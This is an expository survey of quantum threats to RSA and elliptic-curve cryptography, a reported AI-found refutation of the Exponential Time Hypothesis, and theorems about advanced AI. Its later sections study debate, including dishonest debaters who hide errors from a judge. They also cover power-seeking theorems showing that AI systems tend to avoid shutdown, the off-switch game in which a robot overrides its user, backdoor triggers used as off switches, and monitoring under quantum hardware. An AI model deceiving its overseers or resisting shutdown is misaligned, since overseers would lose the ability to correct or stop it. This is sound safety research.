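| RSA-2048 | Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million for 8 hours | Flat grid with links between neighbours, 0.1% gate errors, one round of checks per microsecond |
| RSA-2048 | Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million for under a week | The same |
| RSA-2048 | Iceberg Quantum, 2026 | Under 100,000 | The same error rate and speed, with links between distant qubits |
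| 256-bit elliptic curve | Google, 2026 | Under 500,000 for minutes | Superconducting chip, flat layout, 0.1% gate errors |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Caltech and Oratomic, 2026 | About 26,000 for a few days | Atoms that can move next to one another, about a thousand times slower per round |

The 26,000 figure at the bottom of the table is for a different code and a different machine, so it isn't directly comparable with the 20 million at the top. Caltech and Oratomic estimate that breaking RSA-2048 on such a machine would take 10 to 100 times longer than breaking the elliptic curve. All the designs also assume that builders can keep error rates low across well over a hundred times as many qubits as the processors in the sampling and error-correction experiments had.

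The estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA fell by a factor of 20 within six years of the 2019 estimate, even without any change in hardware. This should worry people who rely on RSA, because anyone who used the 2019 figure to decide when to replace it overestimated how many qubits an attack would require.

### The reported refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A conditional theorem can also lose its value if the conjecture it assumes turns out to be false. One of the most widely used conjectures in computer science is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of clauses with at most three variables each. ETH states that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed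 δ > 0. This is a much stronger claim than P ≠ NP.

On 26 October 2026, Aaronson (2026) reported on his blog that an OpenAI model had refuted ETH with an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as exp(n/√log n). Anthropic published its own refutation hours later. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the general running time of both algorithms as

2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))),

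for clauses of any fixed length. Both algorithms also count the solutions. The faster rate that Aaronson mentioned applies when the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n. In either case the exponent eventually drops below δn for every δ > 0, but extremely slowly.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's methods with the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)", which has five solutions. The clauses share x₂, so one cannot count their solutions separately. The method replaces x₂ in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, which turns the count into the polynomial 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second clause depends only on x₃, so the formula splits into two independent parts and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. From this value and the slope of −2, one can recover the true count of 5 at T = 0. For large formulas, it is hard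 to find enough values of T at which the formula nearly splits, and to calculate the slopes efficiently.

OpenAI says that its model found the proof on 16 October and that Lean accepted it the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute ETH. Anthropic also published Lean files. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien, quoted in Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), expects OpenAI's proof to hold up but points out that people must still check that the Lean statement matches the claim.

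Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are helping to organize an independent review, but have said that nobody should take their involvement as certification. Williams, who had doubted ETH for years, told AFP that he felt vindicated (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes the results only as claims. Other specialists already build on them. For example, *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) treats the refutation as established and extends its savings to a general model of computation. ETH is very probably false, since two different companies have produced machine-checked proofs. The human review still matters because it would catch a mismatch like the one in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work.

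None of this helps anyone solve a real formula. Dias and Lima traced the constants through OpenAI's proof for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable. The proof guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only if the number of variables and clauses is more than a billion binary digits long. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms like Anthropic's gain nothing on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

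### What remains of bounds that used ETH

Hundreds of papers prove that some problem is hard if the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is true. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

Brunner and colleagues show that much of this work needs only a small correction. They return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, and prove it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are far too slow to contradict SH. For n = 2^10,000, they reduce the exponent by a factor of less than 100, ignoring constants, while contradicting SH with ε = 0.01 would require a factor of 2^100.

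If a reduction turns a formula of size s into a problem whose relevant size N is about s^b, SH rules out algorithms that solve the problem in 2^(N^(1/b − ε)) steps. The reduction itself may take 2^(s^α) steps for some α below 1. But SH can't be used to separate running times whose exponents differ only by a logarithmic factor, such as to show, as ETH could, that some problems need about 2^(k log k) steps instead of 2^k.

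A bound may still be true even if the conjecture behind it fails. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples of network problems whose solution must be connected. Writing this condition as clauses takes about n log n variables, which makes the new algorithms slower than 2^n.

ETH also supported bounds in quantum computing. In 2018 Cupjin Huang, Michael Newman and Mario Szegedy used it to derive a lower bound on the time needed to calculate exact amplitudes of Clifford circuits with t added T gates. Their reduction puts all settings of a formula's variables in superposition and checks the clauses with Toffoli gates, each using at most seven T gates. One amplitude of the final state is then proportional to the number of solutions. Under ETH, calculating it takes at least 2^(ct) steps for some c > 0. That bound is no longer supported, but t is proportional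 to the size of the formula, so SH still rules out calculating the amplitude in 2^(t^(1−ε)) steps.

In 2010, Harrow and Montanaro built on work by Aaronson and four colleagues to show that two unentangled quantum proofs of about √n qubits each can convince a verifier that a 3-SAT formula with n clauses has a solution. Each proof is a state with D = 2^√n amplitudes, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. A computer that could calculate the verifier's highest acceptance probability in much less than D^(log D) steps could therefore solve 3-SAT in much less than 2^n steps, which would contradict ETH. Under SH, the lower bound is D^((log D)^(1−ε)) steps, which is almost the same.

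The damage is greater for bounds that imply Grover's method is the best possible. In 2020 Aaronson and colleagues introduced a quantum version of the strong form of ETH, which states that for long enough clauses of fixed length, no quantum computer can solve satisfiability much faster than the 2^(n/2) steps of Grover search. Assuming this, they proved that a quantum computer needs nearly N steps to find the closest pair among N points in a space of many dimensions. If the new algorithms are correct, the assumption is false, because a quantum computer can run any classical program. A version for clauses of unlimited length may still hold, and Brunner and colleagues note that its classical counterpart remains open.

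Harry Buhrman, Subhasree Patro and Florian Speelman had based a similar result on a safer assumption, which concerns circuits of polynomial size instead of clauses. Under this assumption, they showed that a quantum computer needs about N^1.5 steps to calculate the edit distance between two strings of length N. The edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turn one string into the other. Turning a circuit into clauses adds a variable for each gate, so a circuit with n inputs and n² gates gives about n² variables. The new algorithms would then be far slower than trying all 2^n inputs.

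Aaronson also reported in October that Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Josh Alman, with a crucial idea from an Anthropic model, had refuted the conjecture about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of n numbers that add up to zero. Their algorithm takes n^1.9992 steps, fewer than the almost n² steps conjectured to be necessary. It does not contradict the quantum version of the conjecture, that a quantum computer needs almost n steps, but a faster quantum algorithm based on the same idea might.

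Researchers have begun to state new quantum results under the weaker hypothesis from the start. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) studies how much memory an ordinary computer needs to reproduce a T-step check of a quantum proof. It shows that roughly T/√(log T) is enough. If the equivalent form of SH is true, no method can reduce the memory to T^(1−ε).

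## Theory about advanced AI written before the systems existed

Researchers also proved theorems about advanced AI long before anyone could build it. Most of this work concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. Some of the theorems come from complexity theory. Most of the proofs have held up, but the assumptions behind them have caused more problems.

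### Aaronson's two requirements

Aaronson compared AI safety with quantum computing in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022, five months after he began working on safety at OpenAI. He says that progress in any science requires either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory. Quantum computing is his example of a field that has the theory. Large quantum computers don't exist yet, but "we can still prove theorems about them". He says a field with neither can't find out that it has taken a wrong path, and its members may end up working on whatever its leaders consider important.

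Aaronson had followed AI alignment since about 2006 but stayed out of the field because it seemed to have neither experiments nor a mathematical theory. He changed his mind when experiments became possible. Systems such as GPT-3, OpenAI's text model of 2020, were not dangerous themselves, but researchers could test safety measures on them. Two years later, the abstract of his talk *AI Safety and Theoretical Computer Science* still described progress on AI safety as "almost entirely empirical".

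He requires the theory to be rigorous, but people can still disagree about it. A proof can be correct while researchers dispute whether its model resembles any real AI system, as is the case for most theorems about advanced AI.

### Debate before a limited judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge, rewarding them only for winning. They hoped this would let people supervise systems whose work is too difficult to check directly.

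Their example of how this might work is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She must say how many are in each half of the range. The true numbers are four and two, so to reach seven she has to lie about at least one half, for instance by claiming four and three. Bob points to the half from 9 to 16, and Alice must split her false claim again. After four rounds her claim is about a single number, such as that 15 is prime, and the judge checks it. For numbers up to 2^100 the debate takes 100 rounds, and the judge only has to check Alice's sums and test whether one number is prime.

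To find out which problems debate can solve, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with any polynomial-time algorithm. Such a judge can solve the problems in P alone and those in NP if one debater may present evidence. Each further turn adds a "there exists" or a "for every", moving one level up the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, because each can be written as an alternating chain of these phrases. PSPACE contains BQP, so in principle a classical judge could use debate to settle any question that a quantum computer can answer efficiently.

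The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge always applies the rules correctly. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity arguments as "analogies only". Their proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which no theorem covers. In their one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time without debate and 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

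### Errors that neither side can find

Around 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument whose fatal error is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

For example, let x be the product of two large secret primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime, but a dishonest debater can claim that x is prime, divide the possible factors into ten intervals and assert that each interval contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but would have to factor x to find out which. The prime-counting debate has the same weakness, since Bob can identify the false half only if he can count the primes in it.

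*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gave protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest protocol, one debater writes out a complete argument in steps that a person could judge, and the other points to a wrong step. The person judges only that step, so the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is.

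Brown-Cohen and colleagues make practical use of an oracle result. Nobody has a formula for human judgement, so they model it as a black box, or oracle. IP = PSPACE can fail when an oracle is involved, so a person questioning one AI system could not rely on that theorem to check its answers. They show that the person can still check answers when two systems compete. They also used Lean to formalize their theorem for judges whose answers vary at random.

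However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument a person can judge may be far too long to write out, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. Debaters can then explore only part of it, which brings back the problem of hidden errors.

### Betting on probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing the second debater's task. The first debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The second, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability instead of having to find the false one. The prover picks a subclaim and bets that its probability is too high or too low. The two then repeat the process on that subclaim, and a person judges the claim that remains at the end.

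Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 0.1, and a second such round reduces the error to 0.01. The prover gains almost nothing from a false subclaim that it can't find. The general proof shows that the estimator can always produce probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth, using a circuit that queries the prover's strategy.

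However, an honest prover can lose if its conclusion needs every subclaim to be true. With 20 subclaims that each have a 5% chance of being false, the conclusion could be certain to fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. An argument is ρ-stable if a doubt of ε about each subclaim causes a doubt of at most ρε about the conclusion. A chain of 20 necessary steps has ρ = 20. If two-thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most do has ρ = 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. The smallest possible ρ equals the size of the smallest fractional certificate, a quantity that Turturean's AI-found proof of 2026 also relies on.

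| Version of debate | Computing the honest side needs | What the person judges | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2018 | Possibly unlimited | The outcome of a polynomial-length debate | A dishonest side can hide errors |
| Doubly efficient, 2023 | Polynomial | A fixed number of steps | A debater must write out the full argument |
| Prover–estimator, 2025 | At most polynomially more than the opponent | One claim at the end | The argument must be stable |

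The guarantee requires a lot of computation. With d levels of splitting, an honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1), which for ρ = 4 and d = 10 is about one four-millionth. The estimator's error must be no larger than that, and the bound on its work grows as the inverse square of the permitted error. If each claim has q subclaims, the full argument has about q^d steps, so for large d the bound shows a saving only if q is greater than ρ², or 16 in this example. But the bound also contains the factor 2^(3q), which is already about 2 × 10^15 for q = 17. The actual work may be much less, since these are only upper limits.

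The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Three new co-authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) added a stronger result about the judge's workload. For any problem that debate with a polynomial-time judge can decide, the number of places in the transcript that the judge needs to look at grows only as the logarithm of the question's length. For a million-bit question, that number is about 20 times a constant.

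### What experiments have found

The theorems concern perfect players, so only experiments can show whether debate helps with existing models. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the judge had not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one, while AI judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. In a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people judged claims about COVID-19 about 10% more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser.

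In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight succeeds when the overseen system is much stronger than its overseer. For a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, their estimates were 52% in a debate game and at most 14% in three other games, including one about finding a hidden flaw in a program.

Debate therefore helps in some settings, but none of these studies tests the PSPACE theorem. The theorem was useful mainly because it suggested the method, which researchers have continued to pursue. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman describes debate between AI systems with a human moderator as his team's main plan for checking answers.

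### Why most goals favour staying switched on

An old argument about advanced AI is that a system with almost any goal has reason to gain resources and to stop people from switching it off. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this argument into a theorem, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

If an AI system has four possible outcomes, one of which is being switched off and three of which require staying on, there are 24 ways to rank them from best to worst. In 18 of those rankings, the best outcome requires staying on. With a thousand outcomes that require staying on, shutdown comes first in only one ranking in 1,001.

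Turner and colleagues' theorem covers any environment with finitely many states in which the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another. Among all the versions of any probability distribution over goals that can be obtained by relabelling the states, at least as many favour the action with more options as favour the other. They define a state's power as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many goals.

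The proof has held up, but its result depends on how one describes goals. Turner showed that the tendency to seek power disappears if goals can be about the whole history of actions and observations instead of the state of the world, because relabelling can then make any behaviour optimal equally often. The theorem also counts goals without showing which ones training is likely to produce.

Turner later became the best-known critic of how people used his result. From 2022 he argued that reward changes a neural network's tendencies during training but need not become its goal. If so, optimal policies are a poor guide to trained systems, and he has warned against citing the theorem as evidence that these systems will seek power. Two extensions answer parts of this objection. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that the result also holds for agents that are not optimal, as long as changing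 an agent's goal can redirect its behaviour widely enough. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered only goals compatible with an agent's training, and found that under simplifying assumptions the agent would still probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Both extensions still assume that the system has something like a goal that one could vary.

### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell suggested a remedy in 2016. They modeled a robot designed to satisfy its user's preferences without knowing for certain what those are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the user decide whether to switch it off.

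If U is the action's value to the user, acting is worth E[U] to the robot, where E means the average over its beliefs. Switching itself off is worth 0. A perfectly rational user permits the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than the better of the other two options, and it is strictly greater if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. The table gives the three options' average values for an action worth either 10 or −10 to the user:

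| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Let a perfect user decide | Let a user who errs 10% of the time decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is 60% confident should wait for either user. At 95%, it should override the fallible one.

Ryan Carey replied in 2017 that designers can also make mistakes in the robot's model of human goals. If they leave out the possibility that a certain action is harmful, the robot is in the bottom row of the table even though the action may be bad, and it treats an attempt to switch it off as the user's error. The guarantee therefore fails in the case where people want an off switch. Carey recommended making shutdown depend on as few assumptions about the rest of the system as possible.

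The robot can also reach the bottom row by learning. This is harmless if its model of people can represent what they really want, but if the model can't, the robot may become confident in a wrong answer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports a more basic concern, that nobody knows how to build a system that plays games in which a machine has to infer what people want. In 2024 Andrew Garber and colleagues dropped another assumption, that the user sees everything the robot sees. They found that a robot with private information should sometimes avoid shutdown even when the user is perfectly rational.

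Aaronson proposed an off switch that does not depend on what the machine believes. Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues had shown how to plant a secret trigger in a small neural network so that nobody can find it efficiently, assuming certain cryptographic problems are hard. A developer could plant one that shuts the system down. Even an AI system that suspected it had a trigger and could change its own code would struggle to remove it without rebuilding itself. But when Aaronson proposed this, their theorem covered only shallow networks.

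### How much talking agreement takes

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start from the same prior beliefs cannot knowingly continue to disagree. Aaronson showed in 2005 that such people can bring their estimates of a probability to within ε of each other by exchanging only about 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. That is about 10,000 bits for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants. His method for people with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/ε^6, which is impractical even for ε = 0.1.

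Aran Nayebi applied this approach to alignment in 2025. In his model, N agents, some human and some artificial, must approximately agree on M objectives with high probability. He proved that in the worst case the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to M, and also with N. This holds however intelligent the agents are, because the bound covers only communication. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is infeasible and that people should first agree on a small set of objectives.

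Like the communication bounds for hidden matching, the proof needs no conjecture about hard computations. But it covers worst cases, and the values of real people may overlap enough to make agreement much easier. The proof also treats alignment as agreement, yet a system could agree with people about every objective and still act badly if its behaviour didn't follow from those objectives.

Nayebi also argues that limited testing will miss rare disasters when a system can encounter very many situations. If a system behaves dangerously in one situation in a million and testers draw 100,000 at random, they have about a 90% chance of missing the problem. He therefore recommends concentrating on situations where mistakes would do the most harm.

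### Whether theory has to come first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that has studied AI risk since the early 2000s, has long argued that people need a theory of reasoning before they build machines smarter than themselves. Its researchers hoped to find idealized algorithms for general intelligence, as minimax is for board games. Minimax chooses a move by assuming the opponent will make the best reply. If designers built systems to approximate an algorithm they understood, they would know why those systems act as they do.

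MIRI's main reason for developing theory early is that an AI system that could take power may behave differently from one that people can still switch off, and no safe experiment reproduces the first case. Newtonian mechanics passed many tests but would still misdirect a spacecraft travelling at close to the speed of light. On this view, a theory has to work in the first real case because a failure there may be irreversible. Researchers at MIRI also doubt that regulators could tell real safety methods from worthless ones without a mature science of AI.

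Christiano, who helped develop debate, argued for finding ways to align whatever kind of AI the field was building, even if nobody fully understood it. He thought good reasoning might be as untidy as biology and have no simple theory. He would propose a method, look for a fundamental reason it must fail, and use that reason to find a better one. He also thought some systems might be safe without any new theory, such as one whose intelligence comes only from imitating people.

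Other critics of MIRI cite the Wright brothers. In 1901 the brothers began to doubt the published data on wings, so they built a wind tunnel and tested more than two hundred shapes. Those experiments supplied the knowledge they needed for a working design.

The history of quantum computing partly supports each side. The threshold theorem showed that error correction could work before any experiment could have shown it. But only measurements revealed the overheating qubits on Google's chip, and Google could then change the circuit and try again. MIRI's argument depends on the claim that there may be no second attempt with advanced AI, and the history of quantum computing provides no evidence about that. Deep learning has made MIRI's programme harder to carry out, because the most capable systems learn their methods from data and people can build them without first understanding those methods.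 But this difficulty does not answer the warning that the first real case may allow no second attempt.

### Would alignment theory survive quantum hardware?

Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, concluded that most alignment research would not have to change if AI systems ran on quantum computers. Most of the work they reviewed tries to give a system the right incentives, which do not depend on the hardware. A quantum computer would only make some calculations faster. They argue that if a design is safe only as long as the system cannot obtain exponentially more computing power, it isn't really safe on a classical computer either.

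They found four possible exceptions, all of which involve monitoring or controlling a system:

- An alarm that reads a system's internal state may fail, because reading a quantum state disturbs it.
- An overseer with a quantum computer might hide from a classical AI system how its reward is calculated, which would make the reward harder to manipulate.
- The same overseer might carry out safety checks that the system being checked could not do itself.
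- Contact with the outside world disturbs a quantum state, but the overseer could not use this to detect a system's side effects efficiently, since measuring the state also disturbs it.

Sevilla and Moreno call their argument exploratory, and later work on debate complicates it. Whether errors in an argument stay hidden depends on what the debaters can compute. The factoring example would fail if the honest debater had a large quantum computer, which could find the factors with Shor's algorithm. A dishonest debater would then need a problem that is also hard for quantum computers, such as learning with errors. The prover–estimator theorem is less sensitive to hardware because it measures the estimator's work by how often the estimator consults the prover's strategy.

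### Exact axioms and their absence

Sevilla and Moreno also say the main difference between the two fields is that quantum algorithms solve problems people had already stated precisely, whereas alignment has no agreed formal statement of the whole problem. Quantum theorists could take their axioms from physics textbooks. Everyone who studied BQP therefore studied the same class, and researchers could say exactly which assumption a sceptic rejected.

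AI systems themselves can be described exactly, so the lack of a description does not explain the difference. Most leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017, and every step of their computation is ordinary arithmetic. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have proved limits on transformers that resemble the results on shallow circuits. With limited numerical precision, a single pass through a transformer can compute only what constant-depth circuits with majority gates can. If the model can write down polynomially many intermediate steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P.

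AI theorists lack an exact way to derive a system's behaviour from its training. The power-seeking theorems assume a distribution over goals, and the off-switch game assumes that the robot has correct beliefs about its user. Neither assumption follows from how engineers train a network. In *Theoretical Computer Science and AI Alignment*, Aaronson lists guarantees about how a system behaves on inputs unlike its training data as one area where theory might help. Such guarantees would supply part of the connection between training and behaviour.

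The property to be proved about an AI is also hard to define, whereas quantum theorists need only ask whether a circuit gives the right answer. In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson says that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used to ask him for the complexity-theoretic definition of an AI that loves humanity, and that Aaronson had no answer. Debate does not need such a definition because it treats human judgement as a black box, but its theorems then apply only to people whose judgements are reliable enough.

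AI theory can look much like quantum complexity theory when the property being studied is easy to define. In the same lecture, Aaronson describes a watermark for text written by an AI model. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the next word is normally picked at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's method uses a secret key to make the choice. The words still look random, but anyone with the key can calculate a score that is unusually high for watermarked text. He could prove how many words are enough to detect the watermark, given how unpredictable the model's choices are on average. The proof depends only on the probabilities, so it applies to GPT-3 and to later models with different designs. It does not cover text that someone has rewritten, and paraphrasing with another AI model removes the watermark.
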